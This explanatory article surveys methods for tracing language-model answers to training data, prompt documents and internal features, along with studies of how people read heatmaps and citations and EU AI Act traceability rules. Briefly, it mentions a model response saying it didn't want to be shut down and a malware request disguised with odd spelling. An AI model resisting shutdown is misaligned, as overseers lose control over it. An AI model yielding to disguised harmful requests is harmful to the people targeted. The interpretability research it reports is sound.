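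Some of the influential passages make sense as hints. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was the biography of a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics for the answer that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

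The influence column favours TrackStar, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of training on a passage, because the test measures the effect of one such training step. The test also adds this step after the model has finished learning. If the model has already read thousands of pages with 30-day refunds, one more will hardly change its answer, even though such pages taught it the number. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked the tail-patch test by fully retraining a model without the highest-ranked passages, and considers the test a meaningful substitute for retraining.

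Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text. The gap remained in the models they tested, but it may be smaller in today's much larger models.

Their experiment also showed that a method can fail badly outside a small test. When TRAK ranked the correct sentences among 300 distractors per fact, it scored 0.401 on a measure where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. When it ranked all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

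### Tests with known sources

Researchers have since built tests in which they know where the model got its information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts it couldn't have learned earlier, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then checked what share of the documents about a fact appeared at the top of each method's ranking.

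TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% under the same change. Irrelevant documents that imitated the question's wording reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, though the invented names made its task unusually easy.

Yu and colleagues identify two causes. The useful evidence in a document often consists of a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document buries it. The usual training loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of a token, then

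gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

For a token with a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scored tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. The log-odds also improved three methods in a retraining test on a different dataset. Such large gains from simple changes suggest that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers calculated the scores, not from gradients as such.

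In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive pronoun in "The boy hurt himself". They looked at cases where only the model trained with those sentences preferred the correct version to an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself", and checked whether three influence methods ranked those training sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. How often they did depended on the method, the size of the model and what it had to learn.

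*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025), a benchmark for practical uses such as filtering out toxic training data, also found that no method was best at everything and that results depended on the design of the test. A user who sees a list of "most influential documents" therefore needs to know which method produced it and whether anyone has tested that method on a similar question.

### Many documents, each with a small effect

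Even a perfect method might not find one source for "30 days", because there might not be one. Grosse and colleagues measured a passage's influence as how much the log-probability of a whole response would change if the training data had included one more copy of it. Values above 0.1 were rare, and a value of 0.1 would make the response about 10% more likely. No passage reached 1 for any of the eight responses whose distributions they show.

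Suppose training raised the probability of a response from one in a million to one in ten. That is an increase of 11.5 in the log-probability, so if no passage contributed more than 0.1, it would take at least 115 of them. (This assumes that the effects simply add up, which they don't for near copies.)

The influence was uneven, however. For one model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. Since 1% of several million passages is still tens of thousands, a display of ten documents can show examples of what shaped an answer, but usually not most of it.

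The influential passages may not look like sources. When a model said it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential passages for a version with 810 million parameters merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the version with 52 billion, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. Word matching would probably have missed these passages. Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, so the lists also depend on that choice. Many of the omitted passages seemed irrelevant, but it is unclear whether they were errors or real influences.

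Word order matters too. Training passages had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. A page that says "The refund period is 30 days" could therefore influence the refund answer, while the same fact written as "30 days is the refund period" might have almost no effect.

Grammar is an extreme case of learning from many parts of the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training data. Models still learned the construction from related ones, so what they learned could not be traced to a direct example.

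### When the training data is secret

All of these methods for searching or scoring training documents require access to the documents. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that the developers of the leading models keep their training data secret for commercial reasons. Outsiders can therefore check an answer only against the training data that a developer has published.

| Available to outsiders | What they can check | What stays open |
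|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Word matches and estimates of influence | The exact effect of one page on a large model |
| Weights only | How further training on a page of their choice would change the answer | Whether the page was in the training data |
| Answers only | Whether the model says "30 days" without any documents in the prompt | Which pages it learned this from |

Suppose a shop suspects a developer of training a model on its returns page. If the model is open-weight, the shop could train it for one more step on that page. If the model then became more likely to answer "30", this would show that training on the page can affect the answer, but not that the page was in the original training data. With a closed model, the shop could check whether it completes a long, unusual passage from the page word for word. An exact match would be good evidence that the text was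 in the training data, though perhaps as a copy on another site. The page may have been used even if the model can't complete the passage, because models can learn from pages without memorising them.

Developers can search their own data and publish the results. Liu told VentureBeat that companies with closed models could run OLMoTrace internally. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's choice of method as well as its data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim and ignore negative results from the others. A developer that wanted to play down its use of the shop's page could report a low influence score and leave out a word-for-word match, which the shop could not search for itself without the training data.

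## Can an answer be traced through the model's internal steps?

Researchers have to follow the calculation inside the model to find out whether, when the customer asked her question, it copied "30" from the returns policy, recalled a common refund period, or did both at once. Knowing the web pages from which the model learned that refunds take 30 days wouldn't show which of these happened.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of weighted links that lead from the tokens of the prompt through internal features to the output. (CAGE's graphs link written sentences instead.)

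### Building the graph

A feature is a pattern of internal activity that ideally stands for one thing, such as "a number of days" or "the name of a sport". The model's own neurons make poor features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using features that are easier to interpret. Training minimises

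Σ ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i)

where y_l is the output of the feed-forward block in layer l, ŷ_l is the imitation, a_i is the activity of feature i, and d_i is what that feature adds to the outputs of its own and later layers. The settings λ and c control the balance. The left-hand sum penalises inaccurate imitation. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the right-hand sum roughly counts the active features and pushes the network to use only a few. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

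The imitation is too inaccurate to replace the original. In an 18-layer test model, the version with imitated blocks chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The test used prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so it left out the easiest tokens.

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to the imitation to supply whatever its features missed on that prompt. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The imitation then gives exactly the same logits as the model. The error nodes would make up the difference however bad the features were, so this match is not evidence that the features are right.

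A link's weight is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection. If a "refund period" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.75 to a feature that promotes "30", the link has a weight of 1.5. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software removes the nodes with little influence on the output. The remaining nodes, usually about a tenth of the total, explain about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

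In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, some features estimated the rough size of the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Together they produced 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for the two separate paths than for any exact account of what each path calculates.

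### Two scores for one graph

Suppose a graph for the refund answer contains two features. Feature A copies a number from the policy, and feature B connects refunds with 30 days. The table shows where each node gets its input (the numbers are invented).

| Node | From tokens in the prompt | From features | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "30" | 0 | 0.5 from A, 0.3 from B | 0.2 |
| Feature A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
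| Feature B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The graph replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The other 0.35 comes from error nodes and can't be traced further because those nodes have no inputs.

The graph completeness score gives partial credit. It looks at the inputs of each node separately, measures how much comes from features or tokens, and gives influential nodes more weight. If the output counts as 1, A as 0.5 and B as 0.3, the score is

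(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.81

The same graph can therefore look two-thirds or four-fifths complete, depending on whether the replacement or completeness score is used. The gap between the scores grows with the number of steps. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness stays at 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.64 for a path with two steps and 0.41 for a path with four. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar gap for one prompt, where a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer, which tend to produce longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

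A score of 0.65 means that 65% of the influence in the patched imitation leads back to the prompt. Neither score is the probability that the explanation is correct, because the original model may have reached "30" in another way. The calculation also typically ignores the sign of each link, so a feature that strongly opposed the answer counts as much as one that strongly supported it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original model by switching off features and measuring the effect on other features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, which is good for a prediction about the inside of a model. They also compared how disturbances spread through the original and the patched imitation. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew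 considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore most trustworthy for short stretches of the calculation.

### Where the trail ends

A graph built with fixed attention weights can show that "30" travelled from the policy to the output, but not why the model attended to that "30". This omission is important for the refund answer because a model that selects the number after "refund period" and one that selects the most frequent number could produce much the same graph, just as they could produce the same heatmap.

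Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in real prompts. When "Aunt" reappeared in a text about "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed it with "Sally". The model probably chose that word because it had followed "Aunt" before, but the graph showed only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers say this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless". It is a serious weakness for tracing answers to documents, because models use attention to look up facts in a prompt.

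Unusual text causes a different problem. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitalization, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could see that features related to refusal were active, but not what had triggered them.

The graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. In Claude, recognising a name suppresses the "can't answer" features. If the model recognises the name but lacks the facts, this suppression can help explain why it invents an answer. The graph leaves out the suppressed features unless the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

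The labels given to features can also be wrong. In arithmetic, the researchers could check a feature on every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had misread some features when judging them only from sample texts. For example, they had mistaken a feature that responded to "6 plus 9" for one that responded to any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, which have no complete list of cases to check.

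Outsiders can now try the method with the open-source software described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. It computes graphs for models that have ready-made transcoders, and lets users change features to check whether the output responds as the graph predicts. Customers of a closed model can't do this without the provider's help.

### Several graphs for the same answer

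Even a graph that passes such tests may be one of several that fit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues for the argument that explanations made after training are not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence doesn't single out one as correct.

Suppose, for example, that the model's internal state consists of two numbers, 3 and 1, and the logit for "30" is their sum, 4. One researcher describes the state with the features "refund" (1, 0) and "deadline" (0, 1), while another uses "refund" (1, 0) and "refund deadline" (1, 1).

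| Description of the state (3, 1) | Contributions to the logit | Logit without "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × "refund" + 1 × "deadline" | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 × "refund" + 1 × "refund deadline" | 2 and 2 | 2 |

Both descriptions use two features, reproduce the state exactly and pass an intervention test. Removing 3 × "refund" lowers the logit by 3, and removing 2 × "refund" lowers it by 2, as each researcher predicted. The two experiments make different changes to the model, so their results can't show which list of features the model "really" uses. One list may describe other prompts with fewer active features, but that would only make it the simpler description.

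Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show this freedom. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a pattern in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model also works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful to it.

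The features in a graph also depend on the size of the transcoder. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to split such behaviour into even more specific features. For the same customer question, a graph might therefore attribute "30" to one feature for refund periods or to dozens of narrow ones, depending on the transcoder's size.

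Chance can also change the features. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features. Training them with different random numbers produced different sets of features. Random versions matched fully trained ones on some tests, including one that edited the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders are related to transcoders but do a different job, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's graphs. But convincing labels and successful edits are weaker evidence than they seem unless random versions do worse.

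### SHAP scores for internal features

Researchers can also give each internal feature a score, as a heatmap does for words, instead of drawing a graph. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. A sparse autoencoder described the model's state at layer 7 with 32,768 features. A probe, which is a small classifier, was trained to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, then measured how much each feature contributed to the probe's result.

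They tested 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They strengthened each feature individually inside GPT-2 and measured how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful". The size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of these effects. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

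The result for direction looks damning, but the way the scores were averaged could explain it. For this probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

w × (average activity in the 2,000 test sentences − average activity in 100 comparison sentences)

where w is the weight that the probe gives the feature. Both groups of sentences were random samples from the same collection, so the difference between them is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activity of 0.48 in the test sentences and 0.50 in the comparison sentences. Its average score is −0.04, although the probe treats it as evidence for a positive review. The probe's plain weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. SHAP scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did, though still weakly.

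The test is also mismatched, because the SHAP scores explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2, which may not use a feature the same way. A low correlation could come from either SHAP or the probe. The experiment is therefore a useful warning against reading a probe's explanation as an explanation of the model, but it does not test SHAP in isolation.

A more convincing result in the same paper came from a more complex probe. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore no better evidence for internal features than for heatmaps.

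Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed sentences in ways that should affect the features. When they added a clause that expressed an opinion, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed fairly well (AUROC 0.792). When they deleted the only opinionated word, it did little better than chance (0.520). They suspect that a deletion makes small changes to many features. Anthropic's graphs have the same limitation, since both methods are better at showing what is present than the effect of something missing.

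### A model built to be traced

Guide Labs, where Nguyen works, wants to avoid these problems by building traceable parts into a model during training. The company used this approach to build Steerling-8B, the diffusion model on which Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients. Its team includes Julius Adebayo, whose scrambling tests cast doubt on several heatmap methods.

To train it, Madsen and colleagues needed text labelled with concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics, writing styles and types of reasoning. Another model then labelled the training data with these concepts.

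Steerling's concept layer sits after all the ordinary layers and just before the model calculates its logits. It splits the internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of known concepts, which have labels, and u is a weighted sum of unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The model has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones. The residual, ε, is what is left. The step from this state to the logits is linear, so the logit for "30" is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. The final version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

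This exactness is less impressive than it sounds. The residual is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were random. All three rows of this invented table are exact:

| Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual | Logit for "30" | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The right-hand column shows the measure that Madsen and colleagues use to check whether the concepts contribute much to the output. It divides the contributions of known and unknown concepts by the contributions of those concepts plus the residual, ignoring signs. Steerling averaged 87.6%, so the residual contributes fairly little. But the top two rows have the same score, although a reader could understand most of the answer in one case and very little in the other. A separate figure for the known concepts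 would better show how readable the explanations are.

### What happens before the concept layer

Suppose Steerling's display shows that the concept "return policies" added 2 to the logit for "30". That correctly describes the last step. But the ordinary layers below had already processed the documents, drawn on what the model learned in training and produced the state from which the concept layer calculates its concepts. The same concept could be active whether "30" came from the policy or from training. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the whole model is understandable, only that it can answer certain questions reliably.

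A label can also describe a concept incompletely. In an example from the paper, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would still be exact, but a bank checking its loan decisions for gender bias would see only "sports". To check the labels, the team had a language model rate how well each concept's description matches the words the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests the labels are mostly sensible but often imprecise.

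Strengthening a concept should make the model write about it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the text averaged 0.033 without intervention and 1.072 when the team strengthened it in an early version of Steerling. Further training raised this to 1.247, but that training included exercises that taught the model to respond to a strengthened concept and to produce words associated with it. The higher score therefore shows that people can control the model through its concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts play the same role in ordinary answers.

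Steerling also links its output to the input, using a better baseline than most models have. A diffusion model learns by filling in masked tokens, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information. This largely solves the problem of testing a model on text with unfamiliar gaps. But Steerling's input scores come from Integrated Gradients, which changes the input gradually from the mask to the real word. During training a token is either masked or it isn't, so the model wasn't trained on states such as the halfway point between a mask and "30", although Madsen and colleagues say it was.

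They also define input attribution as the change in the logit when a token is replaced by the mask, which is single deletion. Integrated Gradients measures something different, as its scores for the two refund documents showed. Steerling is unusually well suited to simple deletion because its mask is trained. To check whether the answer depends on the policy, a user can mask the policy and run the model again.

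The links to training data are the weakest of the three. Steerling searches for passages similar to its output and, unlike influence functions, doesn't estimate how the output would have changed without them. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also say such a search is meaningful if it compares passages using the model's own internal representations. Steerling's search instead uses a different model to represent the training passages, and a small network to translate Steerling's state into that format. For "30 days", the search might find a page about refund periods, but this would only show that the page and the answer are about similar things.

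### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling's score is about 11% lower. Training them also took 2 to 16 times as much computation, and their scores come from their developers, who may have used different test conditions. The table shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much the layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and design.

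To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, the team trained pairs of models much smaller than Steerling, with and without the layer. The layer only slightly changed how quickly performance improved with more computation, and the team concluded that the loss in performance doesn't grow with model size. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling. Leaving out the residual gave a more direct sign of a trade-off. The concept contribution rose to 100% by definition, but the model's abilities suffered so much that the team put the residual back.

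These figures all come from Guide Labs, as does Nguyen's measurement of how well Steerling's input scores add up. An independent tester could change "30" to "14" in both refund documents. If Steerling still answered "30 days" from memory, the tester could check whether the concept display looked different.

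## Do these displays help people judge an answer?

An accurate heatmap or citation helps the customer decide whether to believe "30 days" only if she reads it correctly and it makes her more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers have tested both conditions with human participants. Some studies only ask people how much they trust or like a display, which is easier to measure but can't show whether their judgement improved.

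### How people read the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with coloured words. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so a word's shade was the only information about its importance. If people judged importance by colour alone, two words in the same shade should get the same rating.

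The shade had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with the length of a word up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. Ratings were lower for words in long sentences, and higher for strongly positive or negative words than for milder ones. People also gave higher ratings the longer they had been at the task.

One participant's comment helps explain the effect of positive and negative words. The full stop after "Room was amazing" was red, but the participant rated it only 3 because a full stop didn't seem important. People were partly rating what mattered to them, so even a faithful heatmap can mislead. If a full stop did make "30" more likely, the customer might also dismiss its colour.

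Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, and again with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Of these distortions, only the effect of word length appeared in all three experiments.

The 60 people also tried two alternatives to the ordinary heatmap. In the first, software predicted which words people would overrate or underrate and adjusted the shades to compensate. This stopped the ratings from drifting upwards over the session but replaced the word-length distortion with a different one that was just as bad. The second was a bar chart, which gives every word the same space. It removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained.

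Neighbouring words can also change how important a word looks, as Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found with 100 participants in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two as a unit. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, the pattern differed and depended more on the word to the right. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict.

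### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict what it would do with a slightly different input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability in 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

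In one test, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new ones again. In the other test, they predicted how the output would change when someone edited the input. The model was wrong on half the original inputs, so the students couldn't do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

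The LIME explanations listed up to five words or table entries with their weights. The results combine both tests:

| Data | Average accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Personal data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME helped with tabular data but had no clear effect on text. The interval for text is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and real harm. Four other methods, including one that combined several kinds of explanation, produced no clear improvement on either type of data.

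One failure involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model rated as positive. It switched to negative when "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so the students had little reason to expect the switch.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, even though it hadn't measurably helped. On text, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people can tell which explanations help them.

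Satisfaction surveys are weak evidence that these displays help people judge an answer. When Dhaini and colleagues asked 20 people to rate their software for comparing heatmaps, the average score on every criterion was above 3 out of 5. This suggests that people found the software usable, but the survey didn't test whether they understood a model better after using it.

### Accepting good and bad advice

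Most people who see a heatmap want to know whether to follow the model's advice, not to predict its behaviour. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words chosen by LIME.

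On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks, and having a person rather than LIME choose the highlighted passages didn't help significantly either.

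On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations did change behaviour. People did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. Whether this raises or lowers overall accuracy depends on how good the AI is. Suppose people accept 95% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and highlights raise these figures to 97% and 60%. If there are only two possible answers, the results are:

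| The AI is right | People's accuracy without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 77% | 74% |
| 84% of the time | 88% | 88% |
| 95% of the time | 93% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the highlights seem to help, although people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than before. Bansal and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had usually used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People could have improved just by deferring to the AI more often.

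Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its recommendation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the AI less. The customer with the refund question is less able to recognise a mistake because she doesn't know the policy.

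### Links to sources

Source links can give people like her information they don't already have. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three source links, both or neither.

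The first two columns of results show how often people gave the right answer. The last two combine those rates for a model that is right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% column is a calculation that assumes people would behave the same way with a better model.

| Added to Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall at 50% | Overall at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
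| Supporting paragraph | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Like the highlights on beer reviews, the paragraph made people agree with Theta more often, whether Theta was right or wrong. Links helped people both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, and Kim and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result. But when Theta was wrong, people given links without the paragraph still repeated its answer 68% of the time. They were also more confident in their own answers (5.43 out of 7) than people who saw a wrong answer with nothing added (4.92).

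Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may also click more. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

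ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers, but Kim and colleagues took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the links had no connection to how the answers were produced. The benefit therefore came from sources that people could use to check a statement, whether or not those sources had influenced it. Kim and colleagues found that the links were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Links to poor sources might not help, and could make a wrong answer look more credible.

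Some people misunderstand what a citation shows. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One saw a citation as an explanation in itself, because it implied the information had come from that source. But the experiments on citations from memory showed that a model can cite a document it didn't use.

### Trust without checking

A citation can also reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The software found the citations by searching the web after the chatbot had answered, so they could not have influenced the answer. For some participants, the software replaced these citations with random ones from other people's questions.

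People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations had no more effect than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, although they could see the web address by moving the mouse over the number. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have been suspicious already, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust.

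The effect on trust was small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Ding and colleagues also seem to have analyzed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Because they measured only trust, their experiment can't show whether citations led anyone to believe a false answer.

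Lower trust doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that breaks an answer about research papers into claims and links them to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary display, by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But their reliance on the model's answers and their confidence did not change significantly, though a study this small could have missed a modest change. *PaperTrail* also reports that several participants made few edits because they were short of time.

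### Making a source quick to check

Time may be the main obstacle, because a reader given a link to a long web page still has to find the relevant sentence. Kim and colleagues' experiment offers weak evidence that people do better when they can check an answer on the spot. Three of Theta's twelve wrong answers came with a paragraph that contradicted them. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the paragraph contradicted the wrong answer, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The contradictions weren't randomly assigned, so those questions may also have been easier.

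For the refund question, the assistant could show the relevant sentence from the returns policy directly below "30 days", along with the document's date. If the policy said 14 days, the customer could see the mistake without opening anything. That seems more useful to her than a heatmap of the whole prompt, though neither Kim's nor Ding's team compared a quoted sentence with a link. But participants in *PaperTrail* had the evidence linked to each claim and still didn't rely on the model measurably less.

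If the policy itself were out of date, the customer would check the answer against it, find that the two matched, and still return her purchase too late.

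## What can these scores prove to an auditor or a regulator?

A customer can judge "30 days" only by what the assistant shows her, but an auditor can ask the company for records and tests, which the law requires it to have for some systems. The EU's AI Act requires "traceability", but it uses the word for logs, not for a score.

### What the AI Act requires

Most of the relevant rules apply to "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where these systems are used. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer.

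Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces.

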